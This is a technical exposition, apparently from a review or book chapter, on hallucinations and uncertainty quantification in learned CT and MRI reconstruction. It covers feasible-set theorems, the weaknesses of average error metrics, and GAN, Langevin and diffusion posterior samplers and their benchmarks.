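Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues (2026), in *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems*, work out how large such transfers can be. They start from a set M of realistic images, a forward model f and a limit ε on the size of the noise. The feasible set of a measurement y contains every realistic image that could have produced it:

F_y = { x in M : ‖y − f(x)‖ < ε }

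The diameter of a feasible set is the greatest distance between two of its members. The worst-case kernel size is the largest diameter over all possible measurements, so it measures how far apart two realistic images can be when both fit the same scan. Any single image is at least half the diameter away from one of the two most distant members, so the worst-case error of any method is at least half the kernel size.

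The four-pixel scan shows how the limit depends on the scanner. Suppose that only the flat image and the two diagonals are realistic, the row and column sums are exact, and the error on a fifth ray, through the top-left and bottom-right pixels, is below ε.

| Fifth ray | Images that the same data can fit | Worst-case kernel size | Lower limit on the worst error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | All three | 4 | 2 |
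| ε = 1.5 | The flat image and one of the diagonals | 2 | 1 |
| ε = 0.5 | Only one | 0 | 0 |

In the middle row, a reading of 5 fits both the flat image, with a ray sum of 4, and the falling diagonal, with a ray sum of 6. Only the image halfway between them keeps the worst error at 1, and that image isn't realistic. A method that returns only realistic images risks an error of 2.

Most of the theorems concern methods whose output is always realistic and also consistent, meaning it would reproduce the measured data to within the noise limit ε. The error of such a method cannot exceed the kernel size. The method can only transfer a detail d that changes the data by at most 2ε, because the data produced by the true image and by the reconstruction must both lie within ε of the same measurement.

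Iagaru and colleagues define a hallucination of size η using the true image x and another realistic image, x + d. A method hallucinates if, for a given set of noise values, every output lies within η of x + d and at least η away from x, and for at least one of these noise values the output includes x + d exactly. The detail d can add a false structure or remove a real one, so the definition also covers missed structures. When a method returns several samples, all of them must be close to the false image. A diffusion model whose samples disagree about a lesion therefore does not hallucinate it in this sense, although a radiologist who sees only one sample could still be misled.

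Their main theorem gives necessary and sufficient conditions. If c = f(x + d) − f(x) is the change that the detail makes to the data, then

f(x) + e = f(x + d) + (e − c)

The data from a patient without the detail are thus the same as data from a patient who has it, with different noise. For details of size 2η or more, a consistent and realistic method hallucinates d on x exactly when it does two things for these shifted noise values:

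- It stays within η of x + d when x + d is the true image.
- For at least one of the values, its output includes x + d exactly.

The test therefore checks a method's accuracy on patients who do have the detail. A researcher can run it on images with known data, without finding a patient for whom the method has failed.

A further theorem shows that some errors are inevitable. Take a measurement whose feasible set has diameter D, and any η smaller than D/2. A method with realistic outputs will hallucinate some detail of size η if either of these holds:

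- It is so stable that its outputs stay within η of a single image for all permitted changes to the data.
- It is consistent, and its outputs for this measurement differ from one another by no more than η.

Every consistent method that returns a single image meets the second condition, because one image has no spread. That image is at least D/2 away from one end of the feasible set, and the true image could lie at that end. Training cannot remove this error; that requires better data or a justified reduction in the set of images that count as realistic. Samples that spread widely over the feasible set avoid the second condition, although some of them will be far from the truth.

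Iagaru and colleagues conclude that adding noise during training does not protect against hallucinations. This does not contradict Genzel and colleagues, who measured sensitivity to changes in the data. Training with noise makes a method more stable, and a very stable method meets the first condition. Such training might still reduce hallucinations indirectly if it makes the method less accurate, for instance by blurring the relevant details.

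The assumption about noise is the least natural one for CT, because Poisson counts have no upper limit. Anyone applying the theorems to CT has to choose an ε that the noise will rarely exceed. The set of realistic images is also unknown and in practice has to be estimated from a finite collection of scans, which tends to make the feasible sets look smaller than they are. The results also depend on the distance measure, and a distance computed over the whole image can be small even when two images differ by a small lesion.

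### Tests on digits, brains and satellite images

None of the experiments by Iagaru and colleagues used CT. In the simplest, they blurred and shrank images of handwritten digits and trained a network to restore them, leaving the digits 1, 3 and 4 out of the training set. Without noise, no two of the original images produced the same small image, so the kernel size was zero. The network restored the first 100 test images almost perfectly, including images of the omitted digits. Unfamiliar content was therefore not enough to cause hallucinations here, because the data still determined the answer. Networks trained with noise made realistic errors, such as turning a 4 into a 9, and these errors became more frequent as the noise and the kernel size grew.

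For MRI, they asked whether medically relevant details could be invisible to a scan that records about an eighth of the usual data. They searched a collection of more than 16,500 brain slices for two that could have produced the same measurements, and found none. So they built such pairs themselves:

1. Copy a detail from one scan and place it in another.
2. Keep only the part of the change that lies in the null space.
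3. Blend the edges and check whether the result still looks realistic.

If the part of a detail that lies in the null space still looks like the detail, the scan cannot show whether the detail is there. This was true of blood vessels, both when the researchers added them and when they removed them, and of a cyst of the pineal gland. A U-Net returned almost the same image whether or not the cyst was in the simulated patient, so it would miss a real one. Much of a larger mass lay outside the null space, and the part inside no longer looked like the original mass. A method consistent with the data could not have produced that mass from a scan of a patient without it. The test is informative about a particular feature, but it requires a known linear forward model and someone to judge what looks realistic.

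To check the size of the errors, the researchers replaced the central ventricle, a fluid-filled space in the brain, in 2,000 scans and kept the 1,686 pairs of original and altered images that met their quality criteria. The U-Net's worst error on each pair was usually above the theoretical minimum, half the distance between the two images, but of the same order of magnitude.

One experiment used a diffusion model to increase the resolution of satellite images fourfold. The low-resolution data could not show whether certain buildings were intact or in poor condition. A group of houses was clearly detectable in the data, and removing its null-space part only blurred it. On more than 160,000 small patches, the model's errors were often close to the theoretical minimum, which suggests that it tended to return a compromise between the possible answers. For the replaced ventricles, the MRI network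 typically returned a result that matched neither of the two images. An error such as a 4 restored as a 9 is harder to notice than a compromise because the result looks like an ordinary digit.

### Why average scores miss a small false lesion

Developers usually rank reconstruction methods by scores that average over the whole image, and a lesion occupies very little of it. Suppose that a 512 by 512 image has a typical error of 10 HU per pixel, and that the software also erases a lesion of 100 pixels with a contrast of 20 HU. The mean squared error rises from 100 to

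100 + (100 × 20²) / 262,144 ≈ 100.15

The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) falls by less than 0.01 dB. If the same software also reduced the error elsewhere by 1 per cent, to 9.9 HU, PSNR would show a net rise of about 0.08 dB, so a developer choosing by PSNR would prefer the version that erases the lesion. But in a patch of 20 by 20 pixels around the lesion, the mean squared error doubles and PSNR drops by 3 dB.

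SSIM has the same weakness, even though it compares small windows. A square lesion 10 pixels wide overlaps about 400 windows of 11 by 11 pixels, or 0.15 per cent of the total. Even if similarity fell from 0.9 to zero in all of them, the image average would fall by only 0.0014.

Competition results fit this arithmetic. Heckel, Jacob and colleagues (2024) note in *Deep learning for accelerated and robust MRI reconstruction* that the best performers in the 2020 fastMRI challenge were all networks trained directly on pairs of measurements and good images. Iagaru and colleagues report hallucinations even among the highest-ranked entries. In *CHEM*, Li, Rosellon-Inclan and colleagues (2025) found that networks of similar accuracy can differ in how much they hallucinate, but they tested only astronomical images and ordinary photographs.

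Kc and colleagues propose comparing small patches of an image with the matching patches of a reference image, one band of spatial frequencies at a time. For each band they compute the correlation between the two patches, which is 1 if they match perfectly. Coarse shapes usually agree even when a small structure is false, and the finest detail disagrees anyway because of noise, so Kc and colleagues look for hallucinations mainly at the frequencies in between. Their software flags a patch if the correlation drops too low before a set frequency, which they choose using examples that experts have marked as false. The method needs a good reference scan of the same patient, so it can help test software before release but can't check a new patient's image.

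### How probable the bad cases are

A feasible set includes every realistic image that fits the data, without weighting the images by probability. In the four-pixel scan without the fifth ray, the earlier prior gave the flat image a probability of 0.5 and the two diagonals 0.4 and 0.1. Software that always returned the flat image would be wrong for half of the patients with these data. If the diagonals had a probability of only 0.01 each, it would be wrong for 2 per cent. The kernel size is 4 in both cases because the feasible set is the same.

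The pineal cyst experiment shows that the scan cannot reveal the cyst, but the harm again depends partly on how many patients with such scans have one. Similarly, the theorem on inevitable errors guarantees only that the method fails for some true image and some noise value, and both could be extremely unusual.

*The Troublesome Kernel* states in its abstract that hallucinations and instabilities, where they occur, are not rare events. Iagaru and colleagues summarise the theorems as showing that a method that is too accurate on specific images will hallucinate with high probability. This probability is conditional on those images, so a clinic's error rate would also depend on how often they occur among real patients. Bhadra and colleagues suggest estimating the probability of hallucinations from large collections of their maps, but leave that to future work.

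## Drawing many plausible images from one scan

If software could draw 1,000 images from a patient's posterior, the fraction containing a lesion would estimate the probability that the patient has one. If 340 contained the lesion, the estimate would be 34 per cent, with a standard error of 1.5 percentage points. The same images could be used to estimate the posterior mean, the spread at each pixel and the probability of any other feature that a radiologist asked about later. Bayes' rule gives the relative probabilities of any images we already have, but it doesn't provide a way to draw them, and there are far too many possible images to list.

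### Markov chain Monte Carlo

Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) is the classical way to draw from a distribution using only such comparisons. Its simplest version is a random walk through the space of images:

1. Start from any image x.
2. Add a small random change to get a candidate x′.
3. Compute the ratio r of the posterior densities at x′ and x. The unknown factor p(y) cancels.
4. If r is at least 1, move to x′. Otherwise, move there with probability r and stay at x the rest of the time.

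In the long run, the walk visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. In the four-pixel example, where the density is proportional to exp(−|t|), the walk always accepts a step from t = 1.5 to t = 0.5 but accepts the reverse step only 37 per cent of the time. Steps in the two directions balance when the walk spends 2.7 times as long near 0.5 as near 1.5.

The random walk slows down as the number of pixels grows. Suppose the posterior for a 512 by 512 image is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 in every pixel, and each candidate changes every pixel by a random amount of typical size s. With s = 0.02, the walk accepts about three candidates in ten million, because tiny changes in 262,144 pixels add up to a large drop in density. With s = 1/512, it accepts 62 per cent. But a random walk covers a distance proportional to the square root of the number of steps, so moving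 a typical pixel by one standard deviation then takes at least 262,144 steps. A volume of 512 voxels on each side would take at least 134 million. Every step requires a simulated scan of the candidate, so at one second per step, the walk would need more than four years to produce one volume roughly independent of its starting point.

Better versions of MCMC need far fewer steps, but Adler and Öktem still judged them infeasible for clinical 3D CT in 2018. They also point out that these methods require a prior with an explicit formula, which in practice meant a crude one. As the pixel grid becomes finer, images drawn from a total-variation prior look increasingly like draws from a Gaussian random field. The sharp edges that make total variation popular appear in the MAP estimate but largely vanish from the samples.

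### Training a network to draw the samples

Adler and Öktem avoided the walk by training a network that turns random noise into a posterior sample in one pass. They used a generative adversarial network (GAN), which consists of two networks with opposing goals. The generator G takes the scan y and an image of random noise z, and returns an image G(z, y). The discriminator D takes an image and the scan, and returns a number. Training adjusts D to give true images higher numbers than generated ones, and adjusts G to close the gap:

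minimise over G, maximise over D: average of [ D(x, y) − D(G(z, y), y) ]

The average is over the noise z and over training pairs of a true image x and its scan y. D's outputs for two images must also differ by no more than the distance between the images. The largest gap possible with any such D equals the Wasserstein distance between the generator's images and the posterior, averaged over scans.

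The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. In the liver example, a pixel in the suspected spot is 40 HU with 34 per cent probability and 60 HU otherwise. If a generator always returns 60 HU, 34 per cent of the probability has to move by 20 HU, so the distance is 6.8 HU. If it always returns the posterior mean of 53.2 HU, the distance is 9.0 HU. The distance is zero only if the generator returns 40 HU in 34 per cent of its runs and 60 HU in the rest. Training a generator to minimise this distance therefore penalises the posterior mean, the faint smudge that squared-error training favours.

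The formula lets us measure the distance to the posterior without knowing the posterior, because two procedures produce the same distribution of image-scan pairs. We can pick a scan at random and draw an image from its posterior, or pick a patient at random and scan them. An archive of true images and their scans contains pairs of the second kind, so training needs no formula for the prior, the likelihood or p(y). But the network then depends on the patients and scan settings in the archive.

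In practice, the plain objective fails. The archive holds only one true image for each scan, so the generator learns to ignore z and return a single image per scan, a failure called mode collapse. When Adler and Öktem trained a generator this way, its samples for one scan were practically identical, and their standard deviation grossly understated the uncertainty. A common remedy is a mini-batch discriminator, which compares several real images with several generated ones, but here there is only one real image to show. Their version gives D two images at a time, and the objective becomes the average of

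½ D(x, G(z₂, y); y) + ½ D(G(z₁, y), x; y) − D(G(z₁, y), G(z₂, y); y)

D must now distinguish a pair containing a true image and a generated one from a pair of generated images. A collapsed generator is easy to detect because its two images are always the same. The two kinds of pair have identical distributions only if generated images are distributed like true ones, so the ideal solution is still the posterior. No theorem guarantees that a network of realistic size, trained on a realistic number of scans, comes close to the posterior.

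The data were ten abdominal scans from the Mayo Clinic's low-dose CT challenge, mostly of patients with liver or lung cancer. Adler and Öktem used nine scans for training and one for testing. To simulate an extremely low dose, they kept about a tenth of the measurements and added Poisson noise until the data corresponded to 2 per cent of the normal dose. The networks received filtered back-projections of these data and processed the volume one slice at a time. The researchers trained on 6,498 pairs of slices and still saw some overfitting.

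### Mean and variance without samples

Adler and Öktem also tried a shortcut they call direct estimation, which uses two ordinary networks and no random noise. The first, T, learns to predict the image by minimizing squared error, so it approximates the posterior mean. The second learns to predict the first network's squared error, (x − T(y))², in the same way. Its ideal output is therefore the average of that squared error given the scan, which is the posterior variance at each pixel. In the liver example, the squared error is 174 when the lesion is present and 46 when it is absent. The probability-weighted average is 90, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 9.5 HU.

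| Task for one slice | Time |
|---|---|
| One GAN sample | 40 milliseconds |
| Mean and standard deviation from 1,000 GAN samples | 40 seconds |
| Mean and standard deviation by direct estimation | 80 milliseconds |

A volume of 240 slices takes 2 hours 40 minutes with the GAN and 19 seconds with direct estimation. The two methods agreed closely on the test patient, which is reassuring about the training, but both learned from the same nine patients, and Adler and Öktem acknowledge that the methods may share a bias. With both methods, the standard deviation never fell below about 20 HU, even in uniform tissue. This is because the normal-dose images used as ground truth were noisy, and the networks learned to predict that noise along with the anatomy.

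Direct estimation doesn't capture how pixels vary together. If a lesion covers 100 pixels, they all darken together when it is present, so their average has a standard deviation of 9.5 HU, the same as each pixel. Calculating it from the variance map alone, as if the pixels were independent, would give 0.95 HU. Adler and Öktem used their samples to test whether a dark spot in the patient's liver was real, and found that assuming independence would significantly understate the variance in such a test. Direct estimation also needs a new network for each new quantity, whereas stored samples can be used to answer questions that nobody thought of during training. But Adler and Öktem had no major difficulty training the direct networks, while the GAN needed a lot of fine-tuning.

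### False vessels in the liver

To an untrained eye, the GAN samples were practically indistinguishable from real normal-dose slices. But some showed bright blobs in the liver that looked like blood vessels and were not in the patient. Adler and Öktem traced them to the training data, which included patients injected with a contrast agent, a substance that makes vessels bright on CT. The generator had learned that livers sometimes contain bright vessels, and a scan at 2 per cent of the normal dose did not rule them out.

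The blobs appeared in some samples and not in others, so the standard deviation was high where they occurred. The example shows how a posterior can be wrong for a patient even if the sampler works perfectly. The hospital knows whether it injected contrast, but the network had no input for that information, so it treated the patient as a random member of a mixed population.

### Langevin sampling with a denoiser

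The GAN learns the prior and the physics together, so a change of scanner settings can require new training data. The alternative is to learn only the prior and to take the likelihood from the forward model. Langevin sampling makes this possible. It is a form of MCMC that replaces blind steps with steps that follow the slope of the posterior:

x ← x + τ ∇ln p(x | y) + √(2τ) ξ

Here τ is the step size, ξ is fresh Gaussian noise, and the gradient ∇ln p(x | y), called the score, points towards more probable images. The noise makes the images spread out over the posterior instead of climbing to the MAP estimate. *Geometry-Aware Diffusion Approximate Posterior Sampling for Sparse-View and Limited-Angle CT* (Brinkmann, Schönlieb and Biguri, 2026) gives the standard proof that, for infinitely small steps, images that already follow the posterior density π will continue to follow it. The gradient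 carries probability uphill at a rate of π∇ln π = ∇π, and the noise spreads it downhill at the same rate.

By Bayes' rule, the score is the sum of a likelihood term and a prior term. For Poisson counts, the likelihood term is Aᵀ(λ − y), which back-projects the difference between the counts expected from the current image and the measured counts. Where the expected counts are too high, this term raises the attenuation. The prior term, ∇ln p(x), is harder to compute because nobody has a formula for how probable a given image of an abdomen is.

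Tweedie's identity obtains it from a denoiser. Let u be a clean image x plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, and let p_σ be the density of such noisy images. Differentiating p_σ brings down a factor of (x − u)/σ² inside the average over clean images, and dividing by p_σ gives

∇ln p_σ(u) = (E[x | u] − u) / σ²

A denoiser trained with squared error approximates E[x | u], the average clean image given the noisy one. The denoiser's output minus its input, divided by σ², is therefore approximately the score of the slightly blurred prior p_σ.

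Suppose a liver pixel has a 95 per cent chance of a clean value of 60 HU (healthy tissue) and a 5 per cent chance of 40 HU (lesion), and that σ is 10 HU. If the noisy value is 45 HU, the probability of a lesion is about 12.5 per cent, so the ideal denoiser returns 57.5 HU. The score is (57.5 − 45)/100 = 0.125 per HU, which moves the pixel up towards the healthy value. The lesion will remain in the image only if the scan data pull the pixel down more strongly than the score pushes it up.

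Plug-and-play Langevin sampling inserts a denoiser D into the update:

x ← x + τ [ Aᵀ(λ − y) + (D(x) − x)/σ² ] + √(2τ) ξ

The same denoiser works with any dose or set of angles, since only A and λ depend on the scanner. A large σ blurs the prior and makes the samples look noisy, but with a small σ the walk gets stuck. If 40 and 60 HU are equally likely and σ is 2 HU, the density halfway between them is less than a hundred-thousandth of its value at either peak, so the walk almost never crosses from an image with the lesion to one without it.

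A second difficulty is that the scan data constrain some patterns of pixels much more tightly than others, and the step size τ has to suit the most tightly constrained one. If the data fix one pattern to within 0.01 and another only to within 1, τ can be no larger than about 0.0001, and exploring the loosely fixed pattern takes on the order of 10,000 steps. Brinkmann and colleagues multiply the gradient by the inverse of the matrix AᵀΣ⁻¹A + γI, where Σ contains the variances of the measurement noise and γ is a small constant, and give the sampler's added noise a matching covariance. The sampler then takes shorter steps in the directions where the data are more informative, and the ideal process still preserves the posterior.

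### Diffusion models

Diffusion models avoid the compromise over σ by stepping through many noise levels, from high to low. At high noise, the distribution's separate peaks merge and the sampler can move between them. As the noise falls, each run settles on one detailed image.

For training, software mixes each clean image x₀ with noise at a randomly chosen level t:

x_t = √a_t x₀ + √(1 − a_t) ε

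The factor a_t falls from almost 1 at the lowest level to almost 0 at the highest, where only noise is left. A network learns to predict the noise ε from x_t and t. If its prediction is e, the score at that level is −e/√(1 − a_t), by Tweedie's identity again, and the estimate of the clean image is

x̂₀ = (x_t − √(1 − a_t) e) / √a_t

The software generates an image by starting from pure noise and working down through the noise levels. Removing all the predicted noise at once would give a blurred average of many possible images, so each step removes only part of it and usually adds a little fresh noise.

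Reconstruction requires the score of x_t given the scan, which by Bayes' rule is

∇ln p(x_t | y) = ∇ln p(x_t) + ∇ln p(y | x_t)

The network supplies the first term. The second has to pull the image towards the data. Shi and colleagues give a template that most diffusion methods for CT follow. In its common form, with A for the scanner and η for the strength of the pull, it runs:

```
x = pure noise
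for each noise level t, from highest to lowest:
    e  = noise that the network predicts in x
    x0 = estimate of the clean image from x and e
    g  = gradient, with respect to x, of ||A x0 - y||^2
    x  = image at the next lower noise level, from x0 and e
    x  = x - eta * g
return x
```

### Where the guidance step departs from the posterior

The template would sample the posterior if g were the exact gradient of −ln p(y | x_t), apart from errors in the network and in the finite steps. But the forward model only says how probable the data are for a clean image, and many clean images could lie behind the noisy x_t. The exact likelihood is an average over all of them:

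p(y | x_t) = average of p(y | x₀) over clean images x₀, weighted by p(x₀ | x_t)

Computing this average at every step would take far too long. Diffusion posterior sampling (DPS), the best-known guidance method, replaces it with p(y | x̂₀), the likelihood of the average clean image. The two agree when x_t almost determines x₀, as it does near the end of a run, but they can differ greatly early on.

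Suppose that x_t leaves two clean values for a pixel equally likely, 40 and 60 HU, and that the scan amounts to a direct reading of 40 HU with a standard error of 5 HU. Let p be the probability of the lesion value, 40 HU, given x_t. The exact log-likelihood rises with p at a rate of

(L₄₀ − L₆₀) / (p L₄₀ + (1 − p) L₆₀)

where L₄₀ and L₆₀ are the likelihoods of the two values. At p = 0.5 the rate is 2.0. The approximation uses the average value, 60 − 20p = 50 HU, and its rate is 20 × (50 − 40)/5² = 8. It therefore pulls towards the lesion four times as hard as it should. With a standard error of 20 HU, the two rates would be 0.49 and 0.50, so the approximation is worst where the data are precise and the clean image is still uncertain. A reading of 50 HU exposes the flaw in another way. The approximation treats the average as a perfect fit, although both of the possible values miss the reading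 by two standard errors.

Webber and Reader describe DPS as slow but highly accurate compared with the cruder approach of applying the ordinary likelihood gradient directly to the noisy image. That ranking is fair, but it does not mean the DPS samples are exact.

The choice of the strength η also departs from Bayes' rule, in which the scan's noise level determines how strongly the data influence the image. Shi and colleagues instead searched between 0.0001 and 1,000 for the η that gave the lowest mean squared error on ten training images. For DPS, the best value was 10 for medical images, 1 for industrial ones and 0.05 for scans of rock. This is a sensible way to get accurate images, but η also affects how much the samples differ from one another, and the search doesn't check whether that spread is right.

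Other methods make a separate correction at each step, solving for an image that lies close to both x̂₀ and the data. They can fail if they assume the wrong noise. One of them, decomposed diffusion sampling (DDS), gives every ray the same weight. But the variance of a ray's log measurement is about one over its expected count, so a ray through 20 centimetres of water has about 60 times the variance of a ray that misses the patient. In the tests by Shi and colleagues, DDS reached 31.4 dB with 40 noise-free views, but only 19.4 dB with 80 views and Poisson noise.

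Brinkmann and colleagues weight the rays by their noise and state how their algorithm differs from the ideal process. The algorithm evaluates the prior's score at a noisy copy of the image and the data term at the image itself, solves its equations only approximately, and regularly corrects the image towards the data. It can also add random changes along directions that the scan barely constrains. The user sets the size of these changes, so the spread of the samples in the null space depends on this setting as well as on the prior and the data.

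### How the samplers perform

DM4CT, a benchmark by Shi and colleagues, is the broadest comparison. Brinkmann and colleagues later ran their own method on DM4CT's simulated medical tests, which use 526 slices from one patient. The table gives PSNR in decibels, and its third row shows the best result from the ten diffusion methods in each test.

| Method | 40 views, no noise | 20 views, mild noise | 80 views, more noise | 40 views over 135 degrees | Measured scan of a rock, 60 views |
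|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple iterative method without a learned prior | 30.4 | 26.2 | 24.5 | 26.5 | 27.9 |
| Network trained on pairs | 32.5 | 29.9 | 30.4 | 28.9 | 32.4 |
| Best diffusion method in DM4CT | 32.0 | 27.9 | 28.9 | 29.7 | 28.1 |
| Brinkmann and colleagues, average of ten samples | 34.0 | 29.0 | 28.8 | 33.8 | not tested |

The new sampler's lead is largest in the limited-angle test, where the missing directions leave a large and highly structured null space. With noisy data, the network trained on pairs still does better. The comparison somewhat favours the new sampler, because it was scored on the average of ten samples, which lowers the squared error, while the diffusion methods in DM4CT were scored on single images.

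The rock scan suggests that results from simulations may not hold for measured data. Shi and colleagues scanned two similar rocks at a synchrotron, trained the networks on one and tested them on the other. The best diffusion method was barely ahead of the simple iterative one, and DPS fell to 19.5 dB. They suspect that the limited training data and the differences between the two rocks were responsible. The advantage of diffusion methods can persist on measured data, however. In a smaller test with raw projections from a medical scanner and 40 views, two of them reached 29.1 dB, against 23.1 dB for the simple iterative method. That test needed an improvised correction of the brightness scale because the scanner's calibration factors were unavailable.

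Barba, Kirschner and Béjar (2026), in *Conditional Diffusion Posterior Alignment for Sparse-View CT Reconstruction*, tested a different design on measured scans of walnuts and simulated dental and spine scans. Their method gives a diffusion network a quick, streaky reconstruction as an extra input and also corrects the image towards the scan data during sampling. With 20 views, single samples reached 33.3 dB on the dental scans, 35.8 dB on the spines and 29.6 dB on the walnuts, compared with 33.1, 36.6 and 28.2 dB for an ordinary denoising network. Averaging ten samples raised the diffusion method's results to 34.7, 37.1 and 30.5 dB, above the denoising network on all three.

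Averaging samples can reduce error even when the posterior has several peaks, so its benefit is not the sign of a single peak that Barba and colleagues take it to be. In the liver example, the posterior has two separate peaks, and the mean has a squared error of 90 while a random sample has 180. If samples follow the exact posterior, the squared error is 2 times that of the posterior mean for a single sample and 1.1 times for an average of ten, so averaging ten should raise PSNR by about 2.6 dB. The conditional sampler gained only 0.9 to 1.4 dB in the tests with 20 views and 2.0 dB on larger walnut volumes with 30 views, so its samples resembled each other more than they resembled the truth.

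The loss of diversity can be much worse. Because the network processes one slice at a time, neighbouring slices may not match, and an earlier method reduces the mismatch with a total-variation penalty between slices. When Barba and colleagues added this penalty to their sampler, a single sample was as accurate as before, at 32.6 dB, but averaging ten gained only 0.3 dB because the repeated correction had pulled every run towards nearly the same image. A developer who checked only the accuracy of single images would not have noticed that the samples now showed almost no uncertainty.

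### What the samples cost

A diffusion sampler has to run its network at every noise level. Webber and Reader found that published methods typically use between 100 and 4,000 iterations per image, although methods that skip levels can cut the time by a factor of 10 to 50. If one pass took 40 milliseconds, as in Adler and Öktem's GAN, a single sample of one slice would take 40 seconds with 1,000 steps. The GAN drew 1,000 samples in that time. Drawing 1,000 diffusion samples would take 11 hours, not counting the time to simulate scans.

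These simulated scans can add a lot of computation. Each iteration of the method by Brinkmann and colleagues can require solving four large systems of equations, each of which takes repeated projections and back-projections. Memory is also a limit. Shi and colleagues could not run four of the ten diffusion methods in DM4CT on the 768 by 768 slices of the rock because they needed more than the graphics processor's 40 gigabytes. Barba and colleagues report that their denoising network was up to 18 times faster than diffusion, with similar accuracy. Someone who wants only one good image therefore has little reason to use a sampler. The extra computation is worthwhile only if the differences between samples are meaningful.

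The number of samples needed depends on the question. Under the assumptions given earlier, follow-up becomes the better choice once the probability of a lesion exceeds about 5 per cent. If the probability is exactly 5 per cent, there is a 60 per cent chance that none of ten perfect samples will show the lesion. Estimating that probability with a standard error of one percentage point takes about 475 samples. Ten samples, the number that both 2026 methods averaged, are enough for a good mean image but not for a decision about a rare feature.

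### What realistic samples do not prove

A reader cannot tell whether samples occur in the right proportions by looking at them one by one. A sampler that shows a lesion in 5 per cent of its runs produces images just as realistic as those from a sampler that shows it in 34 per cent. A collapsed generator can also produce a convincing image every time.

Realism is also a poor guide to anatomical accuracy. For the test with 40 noise-free views, Shi and colleagues measured perceptual distance, which compares images using features extracted by a network trained on photographs. DDS scored 0.09 and the simple iterative method scored 0.41, with lower values being better. Shi and colleagues then ran segmentation software on the reconstructions and measured how well the outlined regions overlapped with those from the reference images, on a scale from 0 to 1. The blurry iterative images scored 0.82,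 while DDS scored 0.72, the highest of any diffusion method. They suggest that diffusion methods shift or invent structures to match the training data, while blurry images keep the coarse boundaries in place. They call the test preliminary because the outcome depends on the segmentation software and on how it matches regions.

High accuracy does not show that the prior is right either. Shi and colleagues saved their diffusion model after 25, 100 and 200 passes through the training data and used each version for reconstruction. The earliest version still generated noisy images when run without a scan, so it had not yet learned what CT slices look like. Yet its reconstructions were the most accurate, at 30.7 dB compared with 28.7 dB for the fully trained version. The researchers have no explanation so far.

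An image can match the measurements and still be wrong, because the measurements don't constrain the part of the image in the null space. Barba and colleagues still found hallucinations in samples from 20 views, even though the software had repeatedly corrected the samples towards the data. Averaging the samples removed many of the hallucinations, but it also fades real lesions that the data leave uncertain.

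The samples in that study tended to differ most where the reconstruction was wrong, with a correlation of 0.68 between spread and error on the walnuts. A map of the spread can therefore direct attention to doubtful areas even if its values are not calibrated. Barba and colleagues state that their method does not sample the exact posterior and can still hallucinate. All the samples come from one trained network, so they can all contain a mistake that a differently trained network would not make.

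## When the model itself is wrong: network weights, unfamiliar patients and scanner calibration

A sampler can draw a thousand different images and still give the wrong range, because every draw uses the same weights, the numbers that training fixed inside the network. Suppose a network trained on too few small tumours draws a small tumour in 4 per cent of its runs, when the correct figure for the scan is 34 per cent. More runs would only estimate the 4 per cent more precisely. The spread of the samples shows what remains uncertain if the network is right, but not whether it is right.

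Ekmekci and Cetin (2025), in *Conformalized Generative Bayesian Imaging*, distinguish data (aleatoric) uncertainty from model (epistemic) uncertainty. Data uncertainty would remain even with the best possible reconstruction method and unlimited training data, and only a change to the scan or to the problem itself can reduce it. Model uncertainty comes from incomplete knowledge of the model, and more training scans can in principle reduce it.

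### Splitting the variance

The Bayesian approach treats the network's weights θ as unknown too. Many sets of weights are compatible with the same training scans, and the posterior for the image becomes an average over them. The law of total variance then splits the variance of each pixel into two parts:

Var(x | y) = average over θ of Var(x | y, θ) + variance over θ of E[x | y, θ]

The first term is the data uncertainty, the average spread of the samples from a single network. The second is the model uncertainty, how far apart the mean images of different networks are.

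Suppose three equally plausible networks reconstruct the liver scan from the earlier example, in which a pixel is 40 HU with a lesion and 60 HU without one.

| Network | Probability of a lesion | Mean of the pixel (HU) | Variance of the pixel (HU²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4% | 59.2 | 15.4 |
| B | 34% | 53.2 | 89.8 |
| C | 64% | 47.2 | 92.2 |
| Average | 34% | 53.2 | 65.8 |

The data uncertainty is 65.8 HU². The three means average 53.2 HU, and their variance of 24.0 HU² is the model uncertainty. The total variance is 89.8 HU², which gives a standard deviation of 9.5 HU.

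If all three networks had given 34 per cent, the total uncertainty would still have been 89.8, but all of it would have been data uncertainty, and a repeat scan at a higher dose could have settled the question. When the networks differ as in the table, part of the uncertainty comes from their training. A hospital with only network A would have seen 4 per cent, just below the threshold for follow-up, and decided to wait. If all three networks had given 4 per cent, the model uncertainty would have been zero even if that figure was wrong.

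The division also depends on what information the network receives. Several generators like Adler and Öktem's could draw the false liver vessels equally often, so the formula would count the uncertainty about those vessels as data uncertainty, even though it would disappear if the networks' input included whether the patient had received a contrast agent. *Separating Intrinsic Ambiguity from Estimation Uncertainty in Deep Generative Models* (2026) proposes a related split between the ambiguity in the forward model and the uncertainty that inference adds, so that researchers can test the ambiguity by simulation.

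### Ensembles of networks

Nobody can compute the exact posterior for the millions of weights in a modern network. A deep ensemble is a crude substitute in which developers train the same network several times from different random starting weights and treat the trained networks as equally probable.

Ekmekci and Cetin (2023), in *Quantifying Generative Model Uncertainty in Posterior Sampling Methods for Computational Imaging*, did this with five copies of Adler and Öktem's GAN. They trained the copies on 11,220 chest CT slices with simulated 72-view scans, which took about 10 hours per copy. Each copy drew 128 samples per test scan, making 640 images per scan.

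The average of the 640 images had a structural similarity of 0.933 to the true image, compared with 0.901 to 0.924 for the averages from single networks. The predicted probabilities improved less. Ekmekci and Cetin checked how often the true pixel value fell below the value predicted for each of 100 probability levels. The average gap between predicted and observed frequencies was 22 percentage points for the ensemble and 21 to 37 for the single networks, two of which did slightly better than the ensemble. The ensemble had the best score on some other measures, but a gap of 22 points is still large.

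In their 2025 paper, Ekmekci and Cetin also trained ensembles on an eighth, a quarter, a half and all of the slices. The average model uncertainty fell as the training set grew, as it should. This is a weak test because networks trained on a large but unrepresentative archive can all produce the same wrong answer.

A variance calculated from five networks is also imprecise. If the networks' means follow a Gaussian distribution, the relative standard error of the variance at a pixel is about 70 per cent. The resulting map of model uncertainty therefore shows broad regions of disagreement more reliably than it shows the value at any one pixel.

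### Dropout, and networks fitted to a single scan

Monte Carlo dropout needs only one network. The software switches off randomly chosen nodes at each training step and in each reconstruction run, so each run uses a slightly different network and gives a slightly different image. This takes much less computation than an ensemble, but the spread of the images depends on the share of nodes switched off, which the developer chooses.

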